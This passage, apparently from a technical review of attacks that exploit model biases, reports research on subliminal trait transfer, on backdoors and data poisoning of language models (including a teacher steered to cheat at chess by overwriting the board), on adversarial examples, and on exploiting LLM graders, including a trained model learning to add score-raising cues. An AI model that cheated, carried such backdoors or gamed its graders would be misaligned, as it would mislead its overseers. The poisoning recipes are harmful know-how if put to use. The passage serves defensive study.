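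On this account, the vector makes the teacher talk about owls and incidentally changes which numbers it writes. Filtering removes the mentions of owls but leaves the altered numbers. Learning the vector helps the student predict those numbers, and it also makes the student prefer owls. In another model, the owl vector would affect numbers differently. Blank and colleagues tested this by adding OLMo's trait vectors to OLMo while it predicted number lists from a Qwen model with the same traits. OLMo's predictions got worse.

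Hadley and Gultepe also think the link between owls and numbers is accidental, or **non-semantic**. A meaningful link would be, for example, a cat-loving teacher writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. If transfer depended on such links, adding random noise to the model's weights should blur them and weaken the transfer. But when the researchers used a noisy copy of a model as both teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This is good evidence for accidental links, although noisy models may also be easier to change.

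### Evidence that separates them

The three explanations overlap. A steering vector could be what the move from $\phi(\varnothing)$ to $\phi(s)$ looks like inside the network, and accidents of the weights could produce the small correlations that add up. But the explanations differ on whether the signal should affect other models. If $\psi$ is nearly universal, data made with one model should affect the rest, as the selected preference data did. The signal should stay within one model if the links are accidents, as it mostly does for number lists. Most likely, both kinds of signal exist. Ordinary text has many features that all language models treat alike, whereas a list of numbers has few.

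It is less clear whether students learn a single steering vector. Hadley and Gultepe found one in students whose teachers had been steered, but not in students whose teachers had a system prompt. Their disagreement with Blank and colleagues may come partly from the comparison vector, which Hadley and Gultepe computed from questions about each animal and Blank and colleagues computed from the system prompt. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's lists, and that failed too.

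Another dispute was largely about training settings. Blank and colleagues got no transfer with plain gradient descent (SGD), or when they trained all the weights instead of a small LoRA add-on. Tang and colleagues got transfer while training all the weights with SGD, using a much higher learning rate than the usual optimisers need. This makes it more likely that the failed SGD runs in *Homeopathic Learning* were too short or used too low a learning rate. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026) reports transfer with LoRA add-ons of every size tested.

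Training data can carry a signal for a trait even when the student fails to learn it. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that best predicts a set of number lists, and in 18 of 20 attempts the recovered prompt named the right animal. They could also recover the trait from some lists that had failed to teach it to the student. The student then learned the trait from such lists when it was trained in different ways.

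### A backdoor and a habit of cheating

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether number lists can carry a backdoor as well as a harmless, easily prompted trait such as liking owls. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B teacher models to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teachers then wrote lists of numbers, without names or French, and students, which were copies of the original model, learned from about 90,000 of them. On prompts with female names, the teachers answered in French 95.5% of the time and the three students averaged 23.5%, ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%. The students' rate was 20.2% for female names absent from the teachers' training data, and 0.0% for male names or no name.

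The students learned from more than the numbers, because at each position they matched the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, restricted to tokens that can occur in number lists. When the students had only the numbers, the researchers needed 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many. The rate then peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

In another experiment, the teacher was a larger Qwen model, steered to cheat at chess. It could beat its opponent, a chess engine, only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board position. Students trained to match its probabilities on 100,000 number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that hadn't been steered to cheat. Each student played only 64 games, but all three tried to cheat in at least half of them.

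The same paper gives further evidence that a single steering vector is too simple an explanation. One teacher had learned to imitate a small random neural network, which no system prompt could describe well enough to be useful. Its student trained on unrelated text. On whole-number inputs like those used to train the teacher, the student explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, and a steering vector optimised directly for the task explained 39%. On inputs halfway between those whole numbers, the student explained 29% and the vector only 11%.

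The attacker still appears to need the right base model. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to count letters, and training on its answers to unrelated questions raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base model from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers reached 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%, although it could learn the task from direct examples.

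### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) did pass a trait between model families, by using ordinary text instead of the number lists. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday requests briefly. The requests came from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. They then removed answers that referred to the target, leaving short, ordinary replies such as "A software intermediary" to the question of what an API is. Student models trained on these replies began to name the target as their favourite president, country or religion.

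This worked for most combinations of target, teacher and student, including GPT-4.1 trained on data from Gemma-3. A later version of the paper added three students, all trained on data from Gemma-3-12B. The table shows how often each student named the target. Students trained on data from an unbiased teacher never named it.

| Target | Qwen3 (14B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gemma 4 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
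| Catholicism | 12% | 40% | 38% |
| Ronald Reagan | 96% | 74% | 6% |

The student from the teacher's own family had the lowest rate for Reagan, so a shared family name was no advantage.

Even a short answer allows choices of wording that a list of numbers doesn't. In the pro-British data, one list of things people forget for a party includes "bin liners", where an American would write "trash bags". Draganov and colleagues found that no filter they tried reliably stopped the attack, so such obvious words can't be the whole signal. They suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, which fits log-linearity. Replies to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, worked much better than replies to more constrained ones. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the success rate was above 50% for the most open-ended requests and below 20% for moderately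 open ones.

Success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. Souly and colleagues had found the opposite for backdoors, where a fixed number of documents was enough. The trigger probably explains the difference. Clean text without a trigger doesn't contradict a rule about the trigger, but a neutral answer to an ordinary request does pull the model back from a general fondness for Reagan. The regression for triggered traits gives the same result if one removes the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples of the same kind, and a penalty $a$ on changing the model, the student acquires a share

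$$t = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c + a}$$

of the trait. With $a = 50$, as before, this is 0.40 for both mixtures.

Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoor version, in which mentioning Reagan made the student models favour Catholicism. They poisoned half of its 50,000 training examples and don't report whether a smaller share would have been enough.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker using number lists has to know the victim's exact base model. This is often public, because developers tend to name the open model they fine-tuned. If a system prompt is enough to give the teacher the trait, the attacker only needs to run the model, not see its weights. Steering the chess teacher, however, required access to the network's internal activity. A signal tied to one base model may also be easier to dilute, which is the idea behind distilling from several teachers as a defence.

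An attacker who knows which model the victim uses may still fail to pass on a hidden signal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect weakens or disappears when the system prompt in use differs from the one in training, and the victim chooses both. The strongest results in *Beyond Owls* also required the teacher's probabilities, which a victim would get by training directly on the outputs of a model the attacker had published, but not by downloading a list of examples.

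For Phantom Transfer, the attacker needs to know only what language models have in common and roughly what kind of requests the victim trains on. But the attacker can't predict the result well for an untested model, as the range from 6% to 96% shows. Knowing the student's existing preferences helps a little. In tests with 30 public figures, the attack tended to work better for those the student already favored, though this was less clear in the largest model. The attacker also needs to control a large share of the fine-tuning data.

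## Experiments with inputs aimed at a model already trained

An attacker who can't touch the training data can still choose what to show the finished model. If he has the model's weights, he needs no theory of its biases, because he can calculate a harmful change for each input. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, it looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

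$$\max_{\delta}\ \text{error}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i$$

At each step, PGD moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error and reduces any change larger than the budget $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Typical budgets range from 1 to 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

An attacker without access to the model's weights can design inputs around cues that models of this kind tend to rely on. This tendency may come from an inductive bias, meaning that the learner uses one cue rather than another that predicts the labels equally well. It may also come from the training data, since any learner that fits the data well will use a cue that predicts the labels better than the others.

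The source of the tendency matters to the attacker because it determines which other models share the weakness. A tendency that comes from the learner's bias should reappear in the same kind of network trained on different data, while one that comes from a regularity in the data should reappear in different networks trained on the same data. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to vary the learner and the data separately, or give the learner two equally predictive cues, as in the joined pictures of digits and vehicles.

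### Texture and shape

The best-known tendency of image classifiers is texture bias, which means classifying an object more by its surface pattern than by its shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured it with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while those of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet matched the texture 77.9% of the time.

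These percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) also reports shares of all the pictures. Its ResNet-50 gave the texture's label for 48.4% and the shape's for 11.7%. An attacker who changed the texture would therefore succeed about half the time, without any access to the weights. But anyone who looked at the picture would notice the change, and the test allowed only 16 categories of answer. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet label, they gave the texture's label for only 21% of such pictures on average.

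Geirhos and colleagues also retrained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on a version of ImageNet in which they had repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and the share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. So a ResNet-50 can learn to use shape when texture doesn't predict the label, but this experiment doesn't show which cue it would use if both worked equally well.

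Hermann and colleagues came closer to testing the learner itself. They used figures introduced by the psychologist David Navon, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter. Naming the large letter and naming the small one are both 26-way choices that a perfect learner could always get right. Networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet, an older network, learned it with less data and training. The researchers conclude that texture bias comes from training on ImageNet and not from the networks' inductive biases. (They trained a separate network for each task, so the experiment compares how easily networks learn the two cues. It doesn't show which cue a network picks when both predict the label.)

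Some of the effect comes from how developers prepare training images. Standard training uses random crops, which often cut off an object's outline but keep its texture. With centred crops, the ResNet-50's share of shape answers rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. With larger random crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, the share rose to 62.2%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. An attacker who knows the training recipe can therefore roughly guess how well a false texture will work.

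More recent work questions whether ordinary ImageNet networks depend so heavily on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time instead of putting two in conflict. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when the researchers cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel.

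However, the two treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, this kind of filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so comparisons under a single treatment are safer. After the same shuffling, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy, and people kept 76%. The training procedure therefore matters even when the architecture and the photographs stay the same.

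The cues a model relies on also depend on its training data. Burgert and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 architecture with the same basic procedure on medical and satellite images. The model relied more on colour in the medical images and more on texture in the satellite images. An attacker therefore can't assume that a cue that fools a classifier for household objects will also fool one for tissue samples.

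Kim and colleagues built a new test that shows shape and texture in separate pictures. A standard ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, and 0.77 on the older one. But the 0.49 partly reflects their choice of classes that people and networks could recognise easily from one cue. Their test also never puts the two cues in conflict, so it measures what a network can recognise, whereas an attacker wants to know which cue the network will follow when he adds a false one. The older test's pictures are closer to the attacker's situation, although they spread the false texture over the background as well as the object, as Burgert and colleagues point out.

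### The image frequencies of adversarial examples

Fine textures and many adversarial examples both have high image frequencies. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They used PGD to find the most damaging change within one band of image frequencies at a time. Changes in the middle and high bands moved CLIP's internal representation much further than changes in the lowest band. A low-frequency attack needed a budget of about 16 brightness steps to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack with a budget of 2, and at 16 it left visible wavy patterns.

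Nie and colleagues call this a spectral bias, but the term here refers to frequencies in the image rather than those of the function the model learns. One likely cause is the data. Photographs vary little at high image frequencies, so a faint pattern has more effect there, as triggers do in low-variance directions in Seddik and Seddik's model. Nie and colleagues found a similar preference in other large vision-language models, but these tend to resemble CLIP in data and training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

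The finding led to a defence that removes an image's higher frequencies and checks how much CLIP's representation of it changes. The representation changes sharply for an adversarial example but hardly at all for a normal photograph, so a large change suggests an attack. An attacker who expects this check could alter only the low frequencies, but the alteration would be more visible.

A study of another model seems to contradict this. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures. PGD succeeded on 79% of 400 samples when restricted to low frequencies, 82% when restricted to high frequencies and 81% without restriction. The researchers conclude that the model is vulnerable across the whole frequency range.

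The size of the budget may explain much of the disagreement. Wani and colleagues allowed 8 brightness steps, while the low bands in the CLIP study lagged most clearly at budgets below 4. If nearly any attack works at a given budget, the results can't show which band needs the smaller change. The model was also very unstable in this part of the study: even random noise changed about half of its answers, whatever the band. The experiment shows that low-frequency attacks are possible, but repeating it at 1 or 2 steps would better test whether they are as efficient.

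Neither study shows that relying on high frequencies makes a network fragile. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing which frequencies networks rely on. The researchers started with networks trained to make their internal representations more like brain activity in people looking at pictures. These networks resist adversarial examples better than ordinary ones. The researchers measured how PGD distributed its changes across the frequency bands to find out which frequencies each network relied on.

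Networks were more robust when more of the attack fell in the lowest frequencies (a rank correlation of 0.87) or in a middle frequency band that earlier work had found important for human object recognition (0.98). If relying on these bands made these networks robust, training other networks to rely on them should make those robust too.

Shao and colleagues altered 30% or 50% of the training images to make networks rely more on a chosen frequency band. They kept that band intact and scrambled the positions of the patterns in the others, so that only the intact band showed where things were. The networks did come to rely more on the chosen band, but pushing them towards the middle band made them less robust, and a stronger push reduced robustness further. Pushing them towards low frequencies improved robustness modestly at best, although it shifted their reliance far more than the brain-based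 training had. Pushing them towards both bands at once also reduced robustness.

The near-perfect correlation therefore did not identify the cause of the robustness. Reliance on these bands is probably a by-product of whatever makes the brain-trained networks robust. A network's frequency profile also depends at least partly on its training images, since altering the images changed the profile while the architecture stayed the same.

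### Simplicity bias in modern image models

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) changed the network but not the data. They replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smoother function in CLIP models built on ResNets, then fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10. A setting called $\beta$ controls the smoothing. A value of 1 gives the original ReLU, and lower values give smoother functions.

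To measure simplicity bias, they took two images from different classes and gradually blended one band of image frequencies from the second image into the first. The sensitivity $S$ to that band is the total movement of the model's score along the way, relative to the size of the change in the image. Their measure of simplicity bias is

$$\frac{S_{\text{low}}}{S_{\text{high}}}$$

A higher ratio counts as a stronger bias. The table gives the results for the ResNet-50, with accuracies in percent. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of test photographs for the same classes. MI-FGSM is another attack that uses gradients, while Pixle rearranges pixels and uses only the model's scores.

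| $\beta$ | Ratio | Clean images | CIFAR-10.1 | Under PGD | Under MI-FGSM | Under Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 41.2 | 27.5 | 15.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 96.2 | 90.9 | 40.7 | 23.2 | 17.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 96.4 | 91.4 | 28.1 | 20.9 | 12.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 96.7 | 92.3 | 26.6 | 17.7 | 3.6 |

A stronger simplicity bias improved the model's performance on new photographs but made it easier to attack. An owner who tests only on ordinary photographs would choose $\beta = 0.7$ without noticing the increased vulnerability.

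Smoother activation functions may also give the attacker more useful gradients, so part of the drop may reflect a better attack rather than a weaker model. This can't fully explain the pattern, because Chang and colleagues also found it in a vision transformer whose activation function they left unchanged. They rescaled some of the transformer's internal signals instead, and its accuracy under PGD was 32.5% with the weakest simplicity bias and 17.3% with the strongest. The transformer's accuracy under Pixle, an attack that needs no gradients, showed no clear trend in either direction.

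The direction of this result is consistent with Shah and colleagues' argument that a classifier relying on one simple feature is easy to fool, but the ratio measures sensitivity to image frequencies, not the simplicity of the decision boundary.

These results also count against high-frequency sensitivity as the main cause of fragility. As $\beta$ fell from 1.0 to 0.7, the ResNet-50's sensitivity to high frequencies dropped by a third, but PGD became more effective. However, blending two photographs tests how a model responds to natural differences, while PGD searches for the worst possible change, so a model can be insensitive to natural differences and still be vulnerable to PGD.

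Because the data stayed the same, the differences must come from the changes to the network, though not purely from its inductive bias. Chang and colleagues altered the models after their main training, so the changes affected the function the models computed as well as what they learned afterwards. The paper's tests of transferred attacks varied the attacker's surrogate and not the target. They show at most that a smoother surrogate produces slightly better attacks, so they don't support the paper's claim that a stronger simplicity bias helps against such attacks. PGD reduced a ResNet-101's accuracy to 53.5% with a smoothed ResNet-50 as the surrogate, compared with 55.3% with the original surrogate.

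### Sentence patterns as a sign of topic

Models that read text also respond to cues that shouldn't matter. Wani and colleagues printed a suggested answer on the picture, and Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer 19.2% of the time. Random text changed 6.4% of answers and empty boxes 4.3%, so most of the effect came from what the text said. When the model's original answer was right and the suggested one was wrong, the model changed its answer only 10.7% of the time. This rate is more relevant to an attacker who wants to cause mistakes. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Gemma-3 family, the model with 4 billion parameters changed 20.3% of its answers overall, and the one with 12 billion changed 31.6%.

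A sentence's grammar can mislead a language model even when its words don't hint at an answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies sentence patterns, which it defines as sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. If geography questions usually follow one pattern, a model may treat that pattern as a sign that a question is about geography. In the paper's illustration, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to a meaningless string of words with the same pattern.

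To test this in a controlled setting, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using a different sentence pattern for each kind of fact. They then altered the sentences they used to ask for the same facts. The table shows the share of answers that matched the original fact.

| Model size (parameters) | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by opposites | Usual pattern, random words | Another topic's pattern |
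|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

Reversing the meaning of key words barely changed the score, while borrowing another topic's pattern roughly halved it. The borrowed pattern wouldn't have mattered if the models had simply memorised which names go together. But random words lowered the score even more, so grammar alone was rarely enough, and the example with the meaningless question isn't typical.

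The researchers put the link between pattern and topic into the data, but a rule that ignored the pattern would also have fitted the training examples. To measure how strong the model's bias toward the pattern is, one would have to weaken the link gradually and see when models stop using the pattern, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with the joined pictures. Shaib and colleagues didn't run such a test, so we don't know whether a few questions with mixed patterns would remove the effect.

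The researchers also looked for the effect in models they hadn't trained. When they replaced some words with synonyms in a task of judging the sentiment of short messages, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with familiar patterns and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. However, they counted a pattern as familiar for a given example if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording. A model that succeeds with one wording will usually succeed with a near copy, so some of the drop would appear even if the model had never linked patterns with topics. The researchers know that OLMo-2-7B's training data contained these tasks, but they don't know this for GPT-4o and call that result speculative.

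Shaib and colleagues also found that some borrowed patterns made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, while others made it more likely.

### Answers written for automated graders

Developers often use a language model to grade other models' answers, and anyone who knows which cues the grader relies on can write answers that exploit them. If the good answers in a grader's training data were mostly long and confident, the grader may reward length and confidence even when an answer is wrong. Like people who adapt to a hidden classifier, the writer needs only some idea of what earns a high mark, not access to the grader's weights.

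The lenient grader in *Homeopathic Learning* often misclassified a few old-fashioned fragments as a nineteenth-century persona, so such fragments could inflate a score unintentionally. Someone could also have added them on purpose to score higher. A model trained to maximise the grader's marks could learn to add them without anyone planning it, because training reinforces whatever raises the mark.

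One can test whether a grader relies on a cue by submitting the same answer with and without it and comparing the marks. This doesn't show where the reliance comes from. To find out, one would have to train new graders on examples in which the cue is unrelated to the quality of the answer. If the new graders didn't reward the cue, the original ones probably learned to reward it from their training examples. If they still rewarded it, the cause would lie in the learning algorithm or in the text the model was trained on before it became a grader.

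## Tests of whether hiding the model's biases protects it

A model's owner might try to keep outsiders from exploiting its biases by hiding how it works. The case for this is strongest against poisoning, where the attacker usually gets one attempt and can't watch the training run. An attacker who has to guess what kind of network the victim will train may design the poison for the wrong one. Adding more poison can compensate, but it also makes the poison easier to find.

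The standard objection to hiding a model's biases comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. Designs leak and take years to replace, while users can change a key in minutes.

### Which details could serve as a key

A good key is hard to guess and easy to change. A model's weights meet both conditions, since nobody can guess millions of numbers and the owner can replace them by retraining. The random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data, also meets both. The architecture and the training recipe are weaker keys, because most developers choose them from a short list that an attacker can work through.

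An owner can't protect a model by hiding a bias that nearly all networks share, because anyone can discover the bias and the owner can't change it. Liu and colleagues' linear surrogate, for example, required no knowledge of the victim model. Hiding a model's details can therefore help only against attacks that depend on those details, as attacks that use number lists depend on a shared base model.

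### Poison designed for the wrong network

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark first released in 2020, tested attacks under conditions their inventors hadn't tried. Feature collision, which Nightshade also uses, here alters training images so that their representations match that of one chosen test picture, and the network then puts that picture in the training images' class. Convex polytope surrounds the chosen picture's representation with those of several altered images. The other two attacks plant backdoors without changing labels. The table gives success rates in percent on CIFAR-10.

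| Attack | Original conditions | Unfamiliar architecture | Common training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 4 | 51 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 16 | 12 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 2 | 11 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 86 | 1 |

The clean-label backdoor shows no drop in the third column because its original test already used an unfamiliar architecture. The common recipe combines plain gradient descent with random crops and flips.

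The attacker's ignorance explains only some of these drops, so they are weaker evidence for secrecy than they look. For feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor, the unfamiliar network was a ResNet-18. When the researchers tested both attacks on a ResNet-18 again, apparently with a matching surrogate, feature collision succeeded 4% of the time and the hidden-trigger backdoor 18%. Feature collision therefore lost nothing to the mismatch, because it hardly worked on this network anyway. The hidden-trigger backdoor lost most of its success to the change of network, and the mismatch then reduced it from 18% to 2%. The last column is probably weak evidence for secrecy too, since crops and flips can disrupt poison even when the attacker expects them.

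In a better comparison from the same benchmark, the victim takes an already trained network and trains only a new final layer on partly poisoned data. The bullseye polytope attack, a refinement of the convex polytope attack, succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had that exact network, and 8.5% of the time on average against two networks the attacker had not seen. On a larger image dataset, the success rates were 100% and 10.5%. Hiding the weights and architecture can evidently defeat an attack built around one network's internal representation.

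The attacker can respond by designing the poison on several surrogates. With a tenth of the training images poisoned, this raised feature collision's success rate against unfamiliar networks from 17% to 69%, and convex polytope's from 5% to 37%. Feature collision's success rate against the known network fell from 93% to 79%. Some of the gain may come from surrogates that resemble the victim, but an attacker who has to guess the victim would also include likely candidates.

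In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still cite the benchmark for the "severe performance drop" of attacks that use surrogates, and so test only an attacker who knows the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme. They don't assume he knows the random starting weights, and apparently he doesn't need to. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, attacks on 100 aeroplane pictures averaged a 79% success rate across eight random starts.

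Their experiments also suggest that an attacker can choose easy targets in advance. They trained 100 clean networks from different random starts and recorded how often the networks labelled each test picture correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the aeroplanes that the networks classified most reliably, and 94% of the time on those they classified least reliably. Xu and colleagues offer this measure to defenders, but an attacker with similar data could compute it too. The measure was unreliable on a harder data set with 200 classes, where the networks had too few examples of each class.

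### A trigger designed without a model

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, tested an attacker who knows only that the victim classifies ordinary photographs. He designs his trigger without a surrogate or any images. The aim is a pattern $\delta$ that stands out as much as possible from natural variation, which means maximising

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how photographs vary. The same expression helps determine a trigger's success in Seddik and Seddik's model.

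The attacker doesn't know $\Sigma$, but he knows that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike. Yang and colleagues therefore replace the expression with

$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (\delta_i - \delta_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i \delta_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive and each $\delta_i$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. A checkerboard of $+1$ and $-1$ gives every term its largest possible value, 4 for each pair of neighbours and 1 for each pixel, so it is the best pattern whatever $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are.

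The attacker adds this pattern to 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, changing each pixel by at most 10 brightness steps and leaving the labels correct. The table gives results in percent for six architectures trained from scratch.

| Architecture | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Success with the trigger doubled at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.55 | 95.72 | 99.99 |
| VGG16 | 93.06 | 92.13 | 99.94 |
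| MobileNetV3 | 92.67 | 89.09 | 98.76 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.53 | 98.83 | 99.99 |
| CCT (transformer) | 88.35 | 50.23 | 89.26 |
| ViT-Small (transformer) | 83.81 | 35.77 | 79.63 |

Hiding which of the four convolutional networks was used would have made little difference. An attacker who didn't expect a transformer would have done much worse, though increasing the number of poisoned images to 100 raised success to 76% on CCT and 54% on ViT-Small. The transformers also learned the ordinary task less well, and Yang and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 is too small for transformers.

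Knowing the victim's architecture helped surprisingly little in these tests. Seven rival attacks had the same limit on pixel changes, and those that needed a surrogate used one of the same type as the victim. None exceeded 11% on the ResNet-18 at the same trigger strength. However, 20 images is a very small budget that may favor the checkerboard over its rivals.

Two more papers from 2026, *Diversity Matters* and *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*, study backdoor attackers who control only the data and have no access to the victim's architecture or training. The architecture can still affect how well an attack works. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that the smallest of three common networks resisted backdoors best on pictures of flowers. An owner who picks a resistant network benefits whether or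 not attackers know about the choice.

### Working out hidden details from outside

Outsiders can sometimes calculate what an owner hasn't published. One example is the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty on large weights, a setting that developers choose before training. If training minimises $L(w) + \lambda\|w\|^2$, the slope must be zero at the end for every weight $w_i$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} + 2\lambda w_i = 0$$

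Someone who has the weights and the training data can compute every term in the equation except $\lambda$, and then solve for it. If a weight is 3 and the slope of $L$ is $-0.06$, then $\lambda$ is 0.01. Wang and Gong described this kind of attack in 2018. Real training stops before the slope of $L$ plus the penalty is exactly zero, so in practice an attacker would combine the equations for many weights.

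A language model's outputs can reveal its hidden dimension $h$, the number of values it passes to its last layer. That layer multiplies the values by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but each list of scores is a combination of the same $h$ patterns. An attacker who collects more than $h$ lists can find $h$ by counting how many are linearly independent. The lists also determine the last layer's matrix, up to a change of coordinates. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues used this method on OpenAI's production models through the public interface. Providers can make the attack harder by returning fewer scores.

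Even a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, can reveal something about the training data. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) measures how well an attacker can distinguish training data from other data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the tokens that reveal training data lowered a simple attack's score to 0.548, but an attacker who knew about the removal and used a different statistic scored 0.694.

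None of these methods measures an inductive bias directly, but they help an attacker build a surrogate that learns more like the target.

### Secret keys and random transformations

Some defences against adversarial examples follow Kerckhoffs's principle and keep only a key secret. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a classifier trained on images whose pixels the owner has shuffled within small blocks, in an order set by the key. The classifier withstood its designers' own attacks, including ones that used guessed keys.

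In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) reduced the accuracy of a classifier defended with a secret key to 0% under attack, without finding the key. They knew the trained classifier's weights, so they could train a substitute for the step that depended on the key and use it to work out the attack. Keeping the key secret therefore did not protect the classifier from an attacker who knew its weights.

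Rusu and colleagues' own defence uses a secret random seed to convert each image into another form before classifying it. Guessing the seed seemed impractical, because the classifier's accuracy never exceeded 57% with any of 100,000 wrong seeds, compared with 93% with the right one. Adversarial examples designed on an ordinary network reduced accuracy only to 82%. The seed therefore made attacks harder, but it did not make the classifier robust, since attacks from 23 surrogates together reduced accuracy to 37% and the substitute method alone reduced it to 35%.

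In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya concede that the earlier defence failed and propose a version that also hides the weights of the first and last layers. Attackers who built their own copies with guessed keys succeeded at most 15% of the time. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images from 80% to about 72%, and the researchers say it needs further testing against adaptive attacks. Designers still propose secret keys, as *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) does for a detector of adversarial examples.

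Other defences transform each input at random, so that the attacker can't know what the network will receive. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tuned such a defence to be as strong as they could. Its accuracy on a ten-class set of photographs was 89% without an attack, 85% under a standard collection of attacks that researchers often use as a strict test, and 71% under the usual attack. An attack that Sitawarin and colleagues designed for this defence reduced its accuracy to 6%.

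Defences that obscure gradients stop an attacker from calculating which change to an image would do the most harm, but such changes usually still fool the model. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that many defences relied mainly on obscuring gradients, and that attackers could defeat them by approximating the gradients.

A defence's success against attackers who don't know about it is therefore weak evidence that it works. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tests its own defence, which disguises what a chip's power consumption reveals, against attackers that adapt to it. The disguise reduced one attacking model's accuracy to 45.5%, but training the model on disguised data raised it to 56.5%. The paper describes a fixed disguise with a public rule as obfuscation, and suggests drawing a new secret pattern each time.

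### The price of opacity

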